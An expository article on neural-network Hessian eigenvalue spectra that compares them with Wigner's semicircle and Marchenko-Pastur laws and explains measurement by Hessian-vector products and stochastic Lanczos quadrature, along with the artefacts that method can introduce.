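# The Wigner semicircle law and the shape of neural-network Hessian spectra

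## What is a Hessian spectrum, and what does the semicircle law say?

The Hessian of a neural network is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss that training minimises. Its eigenvalues, which together are called its spectrum, measure how sharply the loss curves in different directions. In a trained network, most of the eigenvalues lie near zero and form what is called the bulk, while a few outliers are much larger. Wigner's semicircle law is a theorem about large symmetric matrices of random numbers, whose eigenvalues form a half-ellipse around zero when plotted as a histogram. Early theorists of neural networks used this shape to model the bulk, but later measurements found a different shape. The difference matters in practice because the spectrum limits how large a step an optimiser can take.

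### Curvature in two parameters

A network turns an input into an output using $p$ adjustable numbers, its parameters, which form a vector $w$. The training data consist of $n$ examples, each an input with its desired output, and a loss $\ell_i(w)$ measures how wrong the network is on example $i$. The training loss is the average, $L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell_i(w)$. Its gradient $\nabla L$, the vector of $p$ first derivatives, points in the direction of steepest increase, so gradient descent repeatedly replaces $w$ with $w - \eta\nabla L$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Most training runs estimate the gradient at each step from a random minibatch of $b$ examples. For classifiers, $C$ is the number of classes.

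The Hessian $H$ of a loss $L$ with $p$ parameters $w_i$ is the $p \times p$ matrix with entries $\partial^2 L/\partial w_i \partial w_j$. An eigenvector $v$ of $H$ is a direction that the matrix only rescales, so $Hv = \lambda v$, where $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. Because $H$ is symmetric, it has $p$ real eigenvalues with mutually perpendicular eigenvectors. A step of length $s$ along a unit eigenvector $v$ changes the loss by about $s\,(v\cdot\nabla L) + \tfrac12 \lambda s^2$. At a critical point, where the gradient is zero, only the second term remains.

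Two parameters are enough to show every case. Take a network that multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, with a single training example whose input and target are both 1. With loss $L = \tfrac12 (w_1w_2 - 1)^2$, the Hessian is

$$H=\begin{pmatrix} w_2^2 & 2w_1w_2-1\\ 2w_1w_2-1 & w_1^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

At $w = (0,0)$ the gradient is zero and the eigenvalues are $+1$ and $-1$. The loss rises along $(1,-1)$ and falls along $(1,1)$, so the origin is a saddle. At $w = (1,1)$ the network fits its example perfectly, and the eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The eigenvalue 2 corresponds to the direction $(1,1)$, where moving a small distance $s$ raises the loss by about $s^2$. The eigenvalue 0 corresponds to $(1,-1)$, where the second derivatives don't determine whether the loss changes. A straight step to $(1+t, 1-t)$ raises the loss by $\tfrac12 t^4$, while moving along the curve $w_1w_2 = 1$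 doesn't raise it at all.

The same reading holds for any $p$. A critical point with only positive eigenvalues is a local minimum, and one with $r$ negative eigenvalues and the rest positive is a saddle of index $r$. Sagun, Evci and colleagues give these standard definitions in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*. A network with millions of parameters has too many eigenvalues to read one by one, so researchers plot the spectral density, which gives the share of eigenvalues near each value. They often track the largest eigenvalue separately and call it sharpness.

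### Two sources of curvature

Differentiating the loss twice splits the Hessian into two matrices with quite different properties. Start with a network that has a single output $f(w)$ and the squared loss $\ell = \tfrac12(f-y)^2$, where $y$ is the target. The gradient is $(f-y)\nabla f$, and the product rule then gives

$$\nabla^2 \ell = \nabla f\,\nabla f^\top + (f-y)\,\nabla^2 f .$$

Averaging the first term over all $n$ examples gives the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$, and averaging the second gives the residual term $R$, so $H = G + R$. $G$ contains only first derivatives of the output and can't have negative eigenvalues, since $v^\top \nabla f\,\nabla f^\top v = (v\cdot\nabla f)^2$. $R$ contains the output's second derivatives, weighted by the errors, and its eigenvalues can have either sign. In the two-parameter network, $G$ is zero at the origin, so the saddle there comes entirely from $R$.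 At $(1,1)$ the error is zero, so $R$ is zero and all the curvature comes from $G$.

Classifiers mostly train on the cross-entropy loss. The network produces $C$ numbers $z_1,\dots,z_C$, called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities $q_c = e^{z_c}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$. The loss is $-\log q_c$ for the correct class $c$. Write the target as a vector $y$ with a 1 in the place of the correct class and zeros elsewhere. The first derivative of the loss with respect to the logits is then $q - y$, and the second is the $C \times C$ matrix $\operatorname{diag}(q) - qq^\top$. With $J$ for the matrix of first derivatives of the logits with respect to $w$, the chain rule gives the form in *Fast Gauss-Newton for Multiclass Cross-Entropy* (2026):

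$$\nabla^2 \ell = J^\top\big(\operatorname{diag}(q) - qq^\top\big)J + \sum_{c=1}^{C}(q_c - y_c)\,\nabla^2 z_c .$$

The first term again belongs to $G$ and the second to $R$. The matrix in the middle of the first term is positive semi-definite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues, because $u^\top(\operatorname{diag}(q) - qq^\top)u$ is the variance of $u_c$ when class $c$ has probability $q_c$. So $G$ is positive semi-definite for both standard losses, as *A New Perspective on Shampoo's Preconditioner* (2024) also notes, and the Hessian can have a negative eigenvalue only if $R$ contributes to it.

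Under squared loss, a perfect fit removes $R$ but leaves $G$, whereas under cross-entropy both can shrink. *Beyond Quadratic Loss* (2026) bounds them using $\varepsilon$, the probability that the network still gives to wrong classes on an example. The largest eigenvalue of $\operatorname{diag}(q) - qq^\top$ is at most $2\varepsilon$. With two classes, this eigenvalue is 0.5 when the network is undecided and about 0.02 when it gives 99% to the right answer. In the residual term, the absolute values of the weights $q_c - y_c$ sum to exactly $2\varepsilon$. The Hessian therefore shrinks as predictions become confident and correct, provided that the derivatives of the logits stay bounded. If some predictions never reach their targets, curvature can remain.

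Many researchers drop $R$ and study $G$ alone, a habit that *Deconstructing the Goldilocks Zone of Neural Network Initialization* (2024) explains by their interest in the outliers, which come from $G$. Sagun and colleagues went further and argued that the full Hessian approaches $G$ as training proceeds. The measurements of Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, count against leaving $R$ out in general. On VGG11, an image classifier with 28 million parameters, $R$ was never negligible next to $G$ and was sometimes the larger of the two. Dropping it is a reasonable shortcut for the top of the spectrum and a risky one for the bulk. (Both papers write $H$ for the matrix called $R$ here, and Papyan's $n$ counts the examples in each class, which makes their formulas easy to misread.)

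### Wigner's semicircle law

Random matrix theory offers a prediction for the spectrum of a matrix about which one knows almost nothing. A Wigner matrix is a symmetric $N \times N$ matrix whose entries on and above the diagonal are independent random numbers with mean zero. Let the off-diagonal entries have variance $\sigma^2/N$. As $N$ grows, the spectral density approaches

$$\rho(x) = \frac{\sqrt{4\sigma^2 - x^2}}{2\pi\sigma^2}\quad\text{for } -2\sigma \le x \le 2\sigma,$$

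and zero outside that interval. The division by $N$ keeps the picture at a fixed width. The squares of the eigenvalues add up to the squares of all $N^2$ entries, so with entries of size 1 the average squared eigenvalue is $N$, and the spectrum spreads out like $\sqrt N$.

For example, if $N = 1000$ and the entries have variance 1, then $\sigma^2 = 1000$ and the edges of the spectrum are at $\pm 2\sqrt{1000} \approx \pm 63$. Near zero there are about ten eigenvalues per unit of length, and roughly 61% of all eigenvalues lie in the inner half of the interval, between $-32$ and $32$. The main features to compare with a measured spectrum are that the curve is symmetric, has no spike at zero, and drops to zero at the edges without a tail.

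Speicher (2020), in *Lecture Notes on "Random Matrices"*, introduces the law with matrices whose entries are $+1$ or $-1$, chosen by coin flip. Histograms of the eigenvalues show no clear pattern for $8 \times 8$ matrices, but at $3000 \times 3000$ they show a clear semicircle that looks the same for every random draw. The shape also hardly depends on the distribution of the entries. For example, the Gaussian orthogonal ensemble (GOE), the version physicists use most, has Gaussian entries with twice the variance on the diagonal, and its spectral density has the same limit.

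Wigner's proof works with moments, the averages of $\lambda^k$ over all eigenvalues. Kirsch and Kriecherbauer (2016), in *Sixty Years of Moments for Random Matrices*, go through it in full. Set $\sigma = 1$ and call the matrix $M$. The $k$-th moment equals the trace of $M^k$ divided by $N$, and one can write this in terms of the entries without finding a single eigenvalue:

$$\frac1N \sum_{i_1,\dots,i_k} M_{i_1i_2}M_{i_2i_3}\cdots M_{i_ki_1}.$$

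Each term describes a closed walk of $k$ steps among $N$ points. Now take the expected value.

1. If a walk uses some link only once, the zero mean of that entry wipes out the whole term. Every surviving walk uses each of its links at least twice, so it has at most $k/2$ different links.
2. A connected set of $k/2$ links joins at most $k/2 + 1$ points. Walks through $r$ points number about $N^r$, while the scaling of the entries and the $1/N$ in front together divide by $N^{1+k/2}$. Walks through fewer than $k/2+1$ points therefore vanish in the limit.
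3. The walks that remain go out and back exactly once over each link, and their links form a tree. For odd $k$ there are none. For $k = 2m$ the number of possible shapes is the $m$-th Catalan number, $\frac{(2m)!}{m!\,(m+1)!}$, which runs 1, 2, 5, 14 for $m = 1, 2, 3, 4$.

For $k = 4$, the walk has two possible shapes. It can visit one neighbour and return, then visit another and return, or it can go two links out and retrace its steps. So the fourth moment is 2, whereas a normal distribution with the same variance would have 3. The Catalan numbers are also the even moments of the semicircle on $[-2,2]$, and since moments determine a distribution on a bounded interval, the spectral density must converge to the semicircle. For general $\sigma$, the moment of order $2m$ is multiplied by $\sigma^{2m}$. Wigner proved convergence for the average over random matrices, and Arnold later proved it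 for almost every individual sequence of them.

The semicircle law describes the proportion of eigenvalues in each interval, but it doesn't determine where any individual eigenvalue lies. Speicher lists rolls of a die among the entries for which the semicircle appears. A die has mean 3.5, so such a matrix is a mean-zero Wigner matrix plus 3.5 times the all-ones matrix, which has one eigenvalue equal to $N$ and $N-1$ equal to zero. At $N = 1000$, the bulk runs from about $-108$ to $108$, and a single eigenvalue sits near 3,500. One eigenvalue in a thousand barely changes the histogram, so the semicircle still appears. When the entries have mean zero, there is no such outlier, because Füredi and Komlós proved that the eigenvalue largest in absolute value then converges to the edge of the bulk. An eigenvalue well outside the bulk is therefore evidence of structure in the matrix, although structure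 below a certain strength, called the outlier threshold, doesn't produce one.

Wigner singled out two conditions behind the proof: the entries are independent apart from the symmetry, and all or most of them have mean zero and the same variance. Kirsch and Kriecherbauer survey what happens when these conditions fail. Some matrices still follow the semicircle law, such as a block matrix that repeats the same two Wigner matrices in its four corners. Others have a different limit, such as a matrix whose non-zero entries fill a band around the diagonal whose width is a fixed fraction of $N$. A matrix with one random value repeated along each diagonal also has a different limit, and its limiting density has no edge.

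A network's Hessian appears to meet neither condition. Its $p(p+1)/2$ distinct entries all depend on the same $p$ parameters and $n$ examples, and there is no reason to expect entries from different layers to have the same variance. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a semicircle, though the spectrum could still be one because the law can hold under some dependence.

Wigner was trying to describe atomic nuclei. Physicists who scattered slow neutrons off heavy nuclei had observed narrow resonances, each a long-lived state of the neutron and the nucleus together, and no theory of the time could calculate them. In 1951, Wigner proposed treating the Hamiltonian, the matrix whose eigenvalues are the energy levels, as a random draw from all matrices with the right symmetry, as *Random Matrix Theories in Quantum Physics* (Guhr, Müller–Groeling and Weidenmüller, 1997) recounts. The semicircle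 was close to a by-product, since he introduced the random-sign matrix only as an intermediate step. The same paper calls a bounded, semicircular level density "totally unrealistic" for most physical systems. The level density of real systems usually grows with energy, and does so exponentially in systems of many particles, according to *Quantum chaotic systems* (Kieburg, 2026).

The GOE's successful prediction was about the gaps between neighbouring levels. If $s$ is the gap in units of the average gap, its density in the GOE is very nearly $\frac{\pi}{2}s\,e^{-\pi s^2/4}$. This density is zero at $s = 0$, so neighbouring levels are rarely close together. A collection of 1,726 gaps from a number of nuclei matched the GOE prediction with no adjustable parameters. A matrix can therefore match the GOE's local gaps without matching its overall eigenvalue density.

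### The Marchenko-Pastur law

The semicircle is a poor candidate for $G$ from the outset, because half of its eigenvalues are negative and $G$ has no negative ones. The natural null model for a matrix like $G$ comes from statistics, where Wishart studied random covariance matrices in 1928. Marchenko and Pastur found their limiting density in 1967. Let $X$ be a $p \times n$ matrix of independent entries with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and form $\frac1n XX^\top$, the sample covariance of $n$ vectors of pure noise. Let $p$ and $n$ grow together with a fixed ratio $\alpha = p/n$. The spectral density then approaches

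$$\rho(x) = \frac{\sqrt{(x_+ - x)(x - x_-)}}{2\pi\sigma^2\alpha\, x}\quad\text{for } x_- \le x \le x_+,\qquad x_\pm = \sigma^2\big(1 \pm \sqrt{\alpha}\big)^2 .$$

When $\alpha > 1$, there is also a spike at exactly zero that holds a share $1 - 1/\alpha$ of the eigenvalues.

The spike at zero appears because $n$ vectors span at most $n$ of the $p$ directions. With four parameters per example and $\sigma = 1$, three quarters of the eigenvalues are zero and the rest spread between 1 and 9. With four examples per parameter, there is no spike, and the spectrum runs from 0.25 to 2.25. When examples vastly outnumber parameters, the curve narrows and looks like a small semicircle centered near $\sigma^2$.

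For a network with one output and squared loss, $G$ has this form, with the gradients $\nabla f$ of the $n$ examples as the columns of $X$. The problem is the assumption that the entries of those gradients are independent. Logistic regression, a one-layer classifier, is a clean test because its output is linear in $w$, so $R$ is zero and $G$ is the entire Hessian. Sagun and colleagues found that the classical law applies when the inputs come from a single Gaussian cloud. With two clouds, one for each class, the structure in the data broke the independence assumption, and the spectrum changed to a bulk close to zero and one large outlier.

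### The spectrum depends on the parametrisation

Hessian eigenvalues depend on both the function a network computes and how its parameters represent that function. The two-parameter network computes the same function at $w = (1,1)$ and $w = (10, 0.1)$, since the product of the parameters is 1 at both points. But the eigenvalues are 0 and 2 at $(1,1)$, and 0 and 100.01 at $(10, 0.1)$.

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved that this happens in real architectures. Many networks use rectifier units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying the weights into a layer of such units by some $a > 0$ and dividing the weights out of it by $a$ leaves every output unchanged. The Hessian changes from $H$ to $DHD$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $1/a$ for the incoming weights and $a$ for the outgoing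 ones. A small enough or large enough $a$ raises the sharpness of any minimum with a non-zero Hessian above any chosen number. In deeper networks, if the Hessian at the minimum has rank $r$ and the smallest layer has $m$ parameters, the same rescaling can make at least $r - m$ eigenvalues arbitrarily large at once.

The argument challenges the idea that flat minima, those with small eigenvalues, are the ones that do well on new data. It extends to any smooth change of variables $w = g(u)$. At a critical point, the Hessian in the new coordinates is $A^\top H A$, where $A$ is the matrix of first derivatives of $g$. If $A$ is invertible, the numbers of positive, negative and zero eigenvalues stay the same, so a saddle keeps its index, but the sizes of the eigenvalues can change. Away from critical points, the new Hessian also has a term proportional to the gradient, and even the signs can change.

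Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023) point out in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* that a Hessian eigenvalue presupposes a metric, a rule for measuring lengths in parameter space. If $B$ is the matrix of that metric, the eigenvalues of $B^{-1}H$ at a minimum are the same in all coordinates, as long as $B$ transforms along with $H$. Researchers usually set $B$ to the identity in whatever coordinates their software uses and then drop it from the notation, so nearly all published spectra depend on an unstated choice of metric.

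*Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) observes that rescaling a network's weights changes the gradient as well as the Hessian, so anyone who rejects curvature because it changes under rescaling should reject gradient-based training too. That seems right for optimisation, because gradient descent works in one particular set of coordinates, and the Hessian in those coordinates governs whether its steps are stable. But rescaling is a problem when someone uses sharpness to predict which of two networks will do better on new data, because a rescaling that leaves both networks' outputs unchanged can reverse which one is sharper.

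## How can the spectrum of so large a matrix be measured?

The Hessian of a network with $p$ parameters has $p^2$ entries. At four bytes each, the entries fill about 1 gigabyte for a network with 15,910 parameters, and a computer can find all the eigenvalues directly. VGG11 has 28 million parameters, so its Hessian would fill about 3,000 terabytes, and the time for a full eigenvalue calculation grows as $p^3$. For networks this large, researchers multiply the Hessian by a series of vectors, without ever building the matrix, and infer the spectrum from the products.

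### Multiplying by the Hessian without building it

The product $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along $v$. For a small step $\delta$,

$$\nabla L(w+\delta v) = \nabla L(w) + \delta Hv + O(\delta^2),$$

so subtracting two gradients and dividing by $\delta$ gives an approximate product. Pearlmutter (1994), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, explained what is wrong with this recipe. The formula needs a small $\delta$, but then the computer adds tiny numbers to large ones and subtracts two nearly equal vectors, and it loses digits both times. His remedy was to differentiate with respect to $\delta$ at $\delta = 0$, applying the rules of calculus to each line of the program that computes the gradient. The result is exact, takes about as much computation as a gradient, and needs memory proportional to $p$ instead of $p^2$.

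The two-parameter network with loss $\tfrac12(w_1w_2-1)^2$ shows the difference between differentiating the gradient and subtracting gradients at two nearby points. At $(1,1)+\delta v$, with $v=(1,1)$, both components of the gradient equal $2\delta + 3\delta^2 + \delta^3$. Their derivative at $\delta=0$ is 2, so $Hv = 2v$, which matches the eigenvalue found earlier. Subtracting the gradient at $\delta=0$ from the gradient at $\delta=0.1$ and dividing by 0.1 gives 2.31 in each component.

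Current software can compute the same product exactly by computing the gradient, taking its dot product with $v$, and differentiating the resulting number. In a benchmark on ICLR Blogposts, this method and two related ones took two to three times as long as computing a gradient when run in the JAX library. In PyTorch, they took four to five times as long for two transformer networks, possibly because PyTorch's compiler didn't yet support the functions involved.

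The largest language models bring back the older recipe. Their training software splits the parameters across many GPUs and discards the information that a second differentiation needs. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, therefore use the centred difference

$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla L(w+\delta v)-\nabla L(w-\delta v)}{2\delta},$$

which costs two ordinary gradients and leaves the parameters where they are. In the small example it gives 2.01 at $\delta = 0.1$.

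### Stochastic Lanczos quadrature

Pearlmutter already listed sampling the eigenvalue spectrum among the uses of his product. The idea rests on moments, as Wigner's proof does. If $v$ is a unit vector and $u_i$ are the unit eigenvectors of $H$, then

$$v\cdot H^k v = \sum_{i=1}^p (v\cdot u_i)^2\lambda_i^k .$$

For a random direction $v$, each squared component averages $1/p$, so the expected value is the $k$-th moment of the spectrum. Computing high powers of $H$ directly is numerically unstable. Stochastic Lanczos quadrature extracts the same information more safely:

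1. Draw $p$ independent Gaussian numbers and scale the vector to length 1. This is $q_1$.
2. Multiply the current vector by $H$, then subtract whatever lies along the current vector and the one before it:
$$\beta_j q_{j+1} = Hq_j - \alpha_j q_j - \beta_{j-1}q_{j-1},\qquad \alpha_j = q_j\cdot Hq_j,\qquad \beta_0 = 0 .$$
Here $\beta_j$ is whatever number makes $q_{j+1}$ a unit vector. Do this $m$ times. Because $H$ is symmetric, each new vector comes out perpendicular to all the earlier ones, although the formula mentions only two of them.
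3. Write the $\alpha_j$ on the diagonal of an $m\times m$ matrix $T$ and $\beta_1,\dots,\beta_{m-1}$ directly above and below it, with zeros elsewhere. Such a matrix is tridiagonal.
4. Compute the eigenvalues $\theta_k$ of $T$, known as Ritz values. The weight $\omega_k$ of each is the squared first entry of its unit eigenvector. The weights add up to 1, and $p\,\omega_k$ is roughly the number of Hessian eigenvalues for which $\theta_k$ stands.
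5. Replace each Ritz value with a narrow Gaussian curve of area $\omega_k$ and add the curves. Repeating the whole procedure with new start vectors and averaging reduces the random error.

In exact arithmetic, $m$ steps reproduce the moments $q_1\cdot H^k q_1$ for every $k$ from 0 to $2m-1$. The $m$ Ritz values and $m$ weights provide just enough unknowns to meet these $2m$ conditions (the condition for $k=0$ is that the weights sum to 1).

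A large Wigner matrix with $\sigma = 1$ is a good test case. Every $\alpha_j$ is near 0 and every $\beta_j$ is near 1. Two steps give Ritz values at $\pm1$ with weight one half each. This distribution matches the semicircle's first three moments, but its fourth moment is 1 instead of 2. Ten steps give ten Ritz values between $-1.92$ and $1.92$, while the true edges are at $\pm 2$.

In *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019) checked the method on the Hessian of a network with 15,910 parameters, trained on 1,000 handwritten digits. This Hessian is small enough to compute its eigenvalues exactly. With 90 steps and ten start vectors, the area between the estimated and exact smoothed curves was 0.0012, compared with an area of 1 under each curve. They also tried a simpler method, which approximates the smoothing curve with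 fixed Chebyshev polynomials. With the same number of matrix-vector products, its artefacts hid almost all the detail of the spectrum.

Few start vectors are needed because $p$ is so large. For 10 million parameters, ten start vectors and a smoothing variance of $10^{-5}$, the error bound of Ghorbani and colleagues is less than 0.05 at any given point with 90% probability. A spike holding all the eigenvalues would be 126 high, but a single outlier would be only about 0.00001 high, so the bound is too loose to be useful for outliers. Lanczos usually finds the position of an isolated outlier accurately, but its estimated weight depends on one random component of each start vector and can easily be several times too large or too small.

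*A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule of thumb that $m$ steps of the method resolve eigenvalues down to about $\lambda_1/m^2$, where $\lambda_1$ is the largest. Ten steps then resolve eigenvalues 100 times smaller than the largest, and 1,200 steps resolve eigenvalues 1.44 million times smaller. The rule suits spectra that thin out from a few large values towards zero, but it would overstate the method's resolution for a semicircle. In the Wigner example, ten steps leave a gap of 0.57 between the two Ritz values nearest zero, whereas $\lambda_1/m^2$ is 0.02.

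### How the method can distort the shape

The choice of width for the Gaussian curves in the last step affects the bulk most. A million eigenvalues at exactly zero show up as a smooth hump as wide as the smoothing curve. On a logarithmic vertical axis that hump is a parabola, which one could mistake for a property of the network. Papyan rescales the spectrum to run from $-1$ to 1 before setting the width at about 0.005, so a few large outliers stretch the scale and blur everything near zero. To avoid this, he computes the top $C$ eigenvalues separately, one for each class, and removes them from the matrix before running Lanczos. This makes the bulk sharper, but he estimates that the extra step takes $C^2$ times as long as the Lanczos run.

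A logarithmic horizontal axis changes the shape of a spectrum even when the estimate has no error. The density per unit of $\log|\lambda|$ is $|\lambda|$ times the density per unit of $|\lambda|$, so a semicircle, which is highest at zero, becomes a hump that peaks at $|\lambda| = \sqrt2\,\sigma$ and falls as $|\lambda|$ approaches zero. Papyan estimated the tail of the residual term $R$ twice, smoothing first on the ordinary scale and then on the logarithmic one. The fitted power-law exponents were 2.7 and 2.2. Both fits had an $R^2$ of 0.99, so a good fit doesn't guarantee that the exponent is accurate.

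Too few Lanczos steps can produce gaps in the estimated spectrum. In one of Papyan's logarithmic plots, the spectrum of $G$ is empty between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$, which he attributes to stopping Lanczos too early. The same plots have a bump at $10^{-5}$ because he added that amount to every eigenvalue to keep the logarithm stable.

Rounding errors cause a different problem by gradually making the Lanczos vectors less orthogonal. Once a Ritz value has converged to an eigenvalue, the recurrence can find the same eigenvalue again. These spurious copies are called ghosts. Granziol (2025), in *HessFormer*, saw several after 25 steps on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They left the range of the spectrum and the shape of the bulk intact, so they mainly make counts of outliers unreliable. Reorthogonalisation prevents ghosts by storing all the earlier vectors and, at every step, subtracting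 the new vector's component along each of them. Granziol advises running fewer than 20 steps without it. Meterez and colleagues found that the plain recurrence lost accuracy at around 100 steps, whatever the precision of the arithmetic.

A very small weight can identify a Ritz value as a ghost. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a genuine eigenvalue should have a weight near $10^{-9}$. Granziol found one Ritz value with a weight of $10^{-27}$ and dismissed it as a ghost.

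Errors in the matrix-vector products are the most dangerous ones for a test of the semicircle law, because they can make the spectrum look like that of a random matrix. With the centred difference, one part of the error grows as $\delta^2$ and another, from rounding, grows as $1/\delta$, so the total error is smallest at an intermediate step $\delta$. Granziol and Juarev estimate typical errors at that step of $10^{-5}$ in 32-bit arithmetic and $10^{-2}$ in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training. They also varied the step on Pythia-160M, a language model with public training data. Between $\delta = 10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$ the outliers stood out clearly, but at $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-2}$ they disappeared and the spectrum looked random. Their theoretical estimate of the best step for 32-bit arithmetic was $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$, which overlaps the range that worked only at $10^{-3}$, so it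 seems safer to try several steps than to trust the formula.

Numerical noise can imitate a random matrix, since its entries are much closer than a Hessian's to being independent, as Wigner assumed. Granziol considers a model in which rounding adds an independent error of typical size $\tau$ to every entry. These errors alone would create a semicircle with edges at $\pm2\tau\sqrt p$. With $p = 70$ billion parameters, even $\tau = 10^{-6}$ puts the edges at about $\pm0.5$.

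The calculation must also use the same matrix at every step. Networks often train with random image flips, or with dropout, which switches off random units. If this randomness continues during the measurement, each product uses a slightly different Hessian. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore removed all randomness from their products, including in the order of the data.

### Model size against depth

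With a fixed budget, a researcher can either measure a larger model or take more steps. The table compares the largest or deepest runs of five projects. Its last column gives $m^2$. By the rule of thumb, a run can reach eigenvalues up to $m^2$ times smaller than the top eigenvalue.

| Work | Parameters | Steps $m$ | Reorthogonalisation | $m^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues | 27 million | 90 | yes | 8,100 |
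| Papyan | 28 million | 128 | no | 16,384 |
| Granziol | 70 billion | 10 | no | 100 |
| Granziol and Juarev | 120 billion | 10 | no | 100 |
| Meterez and colleagues | 150 million | 1,200 | yes | 1.44 million |

Papyan saved memory by skipping reorthogonalisation, so he had to keep only three vectors at a time and could use a single GPU. For a comparable image classifier, Ghorbani and colleagues kept all 90 vectors and used ten GPUs, and the computation took about an hour. Their largest network took three days. Papyan used up to 2,048 steps for his logarithmic spectra, which in theory is enough to resolve eigenvalues 4 million times smaller than the largest. The actual range must have been smaller, because a run without reorthogonalisation uses many of its steps on ghosts, which are repeated copies of eigenvalues it has already found.

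Granziol and Juarev measured an open-weight OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters. Ten steps required only about twenty gradient evaluations over their sample of text. Their method is also faster than HessFormer, which places different layers on different GPUs and leaves most of them idle at any time. On a model with 32 billion parameters, a Hessian-vector product took 22 seconds instead of 90. They argue that ten steps are too few for rounding artefacts to show, which is plausible for ghosts, but ten steps are also too few to determine the shape of a bulk.

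A short Lanczos run is far more informative about the extremes of the spectrum, which Lanczos finds first, than about the eigenvalues near zero. In Granziol's ten-step run on a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, nine of the ten Ritz values lie beyond $\pm4{,}000$, and their combined weight corresponds to about 50 eigenvalues. The tenth, at 0.0145, represents all the rest. On a different text, the corresponding value was about $10^{-6}$. Granziol acknowledges that such a run can't determine whether the remaining billions of eigenvalues are exactly zero or just small.

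Meterez and colleagues instead stored all 1,200 Lanczos vectors for a language model with 150 million parameters, which took about 750 gigabytes spread over 16 GPUs. Each matrix-vector product used 10 million tokens (word fragments), so computing one spectrum meant passing 12 billion tokens through the model, four times as many as it had trained on. Using 100 million tokens per product made no significant difference. One random start vector was enough, because each Ritz value deep in the tail averages over a large block of eigenvalues.

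They also put error bands on the result. For any value $\lambda$, they add one row and one column to $T$ and set the new corner entry so that $\lambda$ becomes a Ritz value. The total weight above $\lambda$, multiplied by $p$, is then a lower limit on the number of eigenvalues above $\lambda$, and including the weight at $\lambda$ gives an upper limit. These limits cover the error from stopping after $m$ steps but not the randomness of the start vector. They tested the method on artificial spectra with known eigenvalues, including power laws, and found close agreement deep into the tail.

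The bands were wider for the full Hessian than for $G$. Meterez and colleagues attribute this to the Hessian's negative eigenvalues, because Lanczos has to find the extremes on both sides before it resolves the values near zero. They estimate that this halves the effective number of steps, which by their rule reduces the reach from 1.44 million to about 360,000.

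## What shape do measured spectra have?

Almost every measured spectrum of a trained network has a tall spike at or near zero and a small number of much larger positive eigenvalues. Researchers first saw this pattern in networks small enough for them to compute every eigenvalue, then in image classifiers with millions of parameters, and most recently in language models. The measurements differ in how many large eigenvalues there are, whether a gap separates them from the rest, and how large the negative eigenvalues are.

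### Exact spectra of small networks

Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, trained networks with two hidden layers to tell apart points from two Gaussian clouds centred at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. The five networks had 18, 74, 162, 282 and 434 parameters. After training, two eigenvalues stood apart from the rest, and larger networks only added more eigenvalues at and around zero. A network trained with squared loss instead of cross-entropy had the same two-part spectrum.

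They then kept the network fixed and widened the clouds until they overlapped. The top two eigenvalues grew by more than they varied across 5,000 runs from different random starting points. The weights stayed about the same size, so larger weights alone can't explain the growth. A more likely reason is that overlapping clouds leave the network with errors and uncertain predictions, which under cross-entropy stop the Hessian from shrinking.

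Sagun and colleagues trained four networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The networks had 10, 30, 50 and 70 hidden units, or 7,960 to 55,660 parameters. The largest 120 eigenvalues formed nearly the same curve in all four, although the biggest network had seven times as many parameters as the smallest. The negative eigenvalues, by contrast, made up a constant share of the spectrum, so their number grew with the size of the network.

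The training algorithm also affects the outliers. A small convolutional network trained with minibatches of 512 digits had as many outliers as one trained with minibatches of 10, but its outliers were larger. Other researchers had taken such differences as a sign that training with large and small minibatches leads to separate valleys of the loss. To test this, Sagun and colleagues trained the image classifier AlexNet with minibatches of 1,000 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, then continued from the endpoint with minibatches of 32. Accuracy rose by about one percentage point, and the loss showed no barrier along the straight line between the two endpoints. A better and a worse solution can therefore lie in the same valley, though the test was lenient because the second run started where the first had stopped.

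### Does the number of outliers equal the number of classes?

Sagun and colleagues expected about one outlier per class, and tested this on artificial data with 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions. Each network had two hidden layers of 30 units and one output per cluster, giving 4,022 to 5,510 parameters. They counted outliers in three ways. The first cuts the sorted list of eigenvalues at the widest gap between neighbours, and the second at the largest ratio. The third puts a threshold at the elbow of the plot, where the steep fall turns flat.

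The table lists the gap, ratio and elbow counts, in that order, for networks with rectifier units. The clusters in the last column had ten times the covariance.

| Classes | Full-batch training | Minibatch training | Minibatch training, wider clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3, 4, 2 | 3, 4, 2 | 2, 4, 2 |
| 5 | 6, 7, 5 | 6, 7, 7 | 5, 6, 5 |
| 10 | 11, 12, 10 | 2, 14, 15 | 2, 11, 9 |
| 20 | 4, 21, 21 | 2, 3, 21 | 20, 21, 19 |
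| 50 | 50, 51, 49 | 50, 51, 49 | 50, 51, 49 |

The elbow rule comes within one of the number of classes in 13 of the 15 runs, the gap rule in 11 and the ratio rule in 7, but the elbow rule also leaves the most to the researcher's judgement. With 50 classes, all the counts are 49, 50 or 51, but with 20 classes and ordinary minibatch training they are 2, 3 and 21. The authors report an exact match for one plotted set of networks, but the counts over the full set support only "roughly one per class".

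Networks with tanh units, which squash their input smoothly into the range from $-1$ to 1, did much worse. For 2, 5, 10 and 20 classes, the gap rule gave 2, 2, 2 and 3 outliers, and the ratio rule gave 3, 17, 4 and 4. There was no elbow to use.

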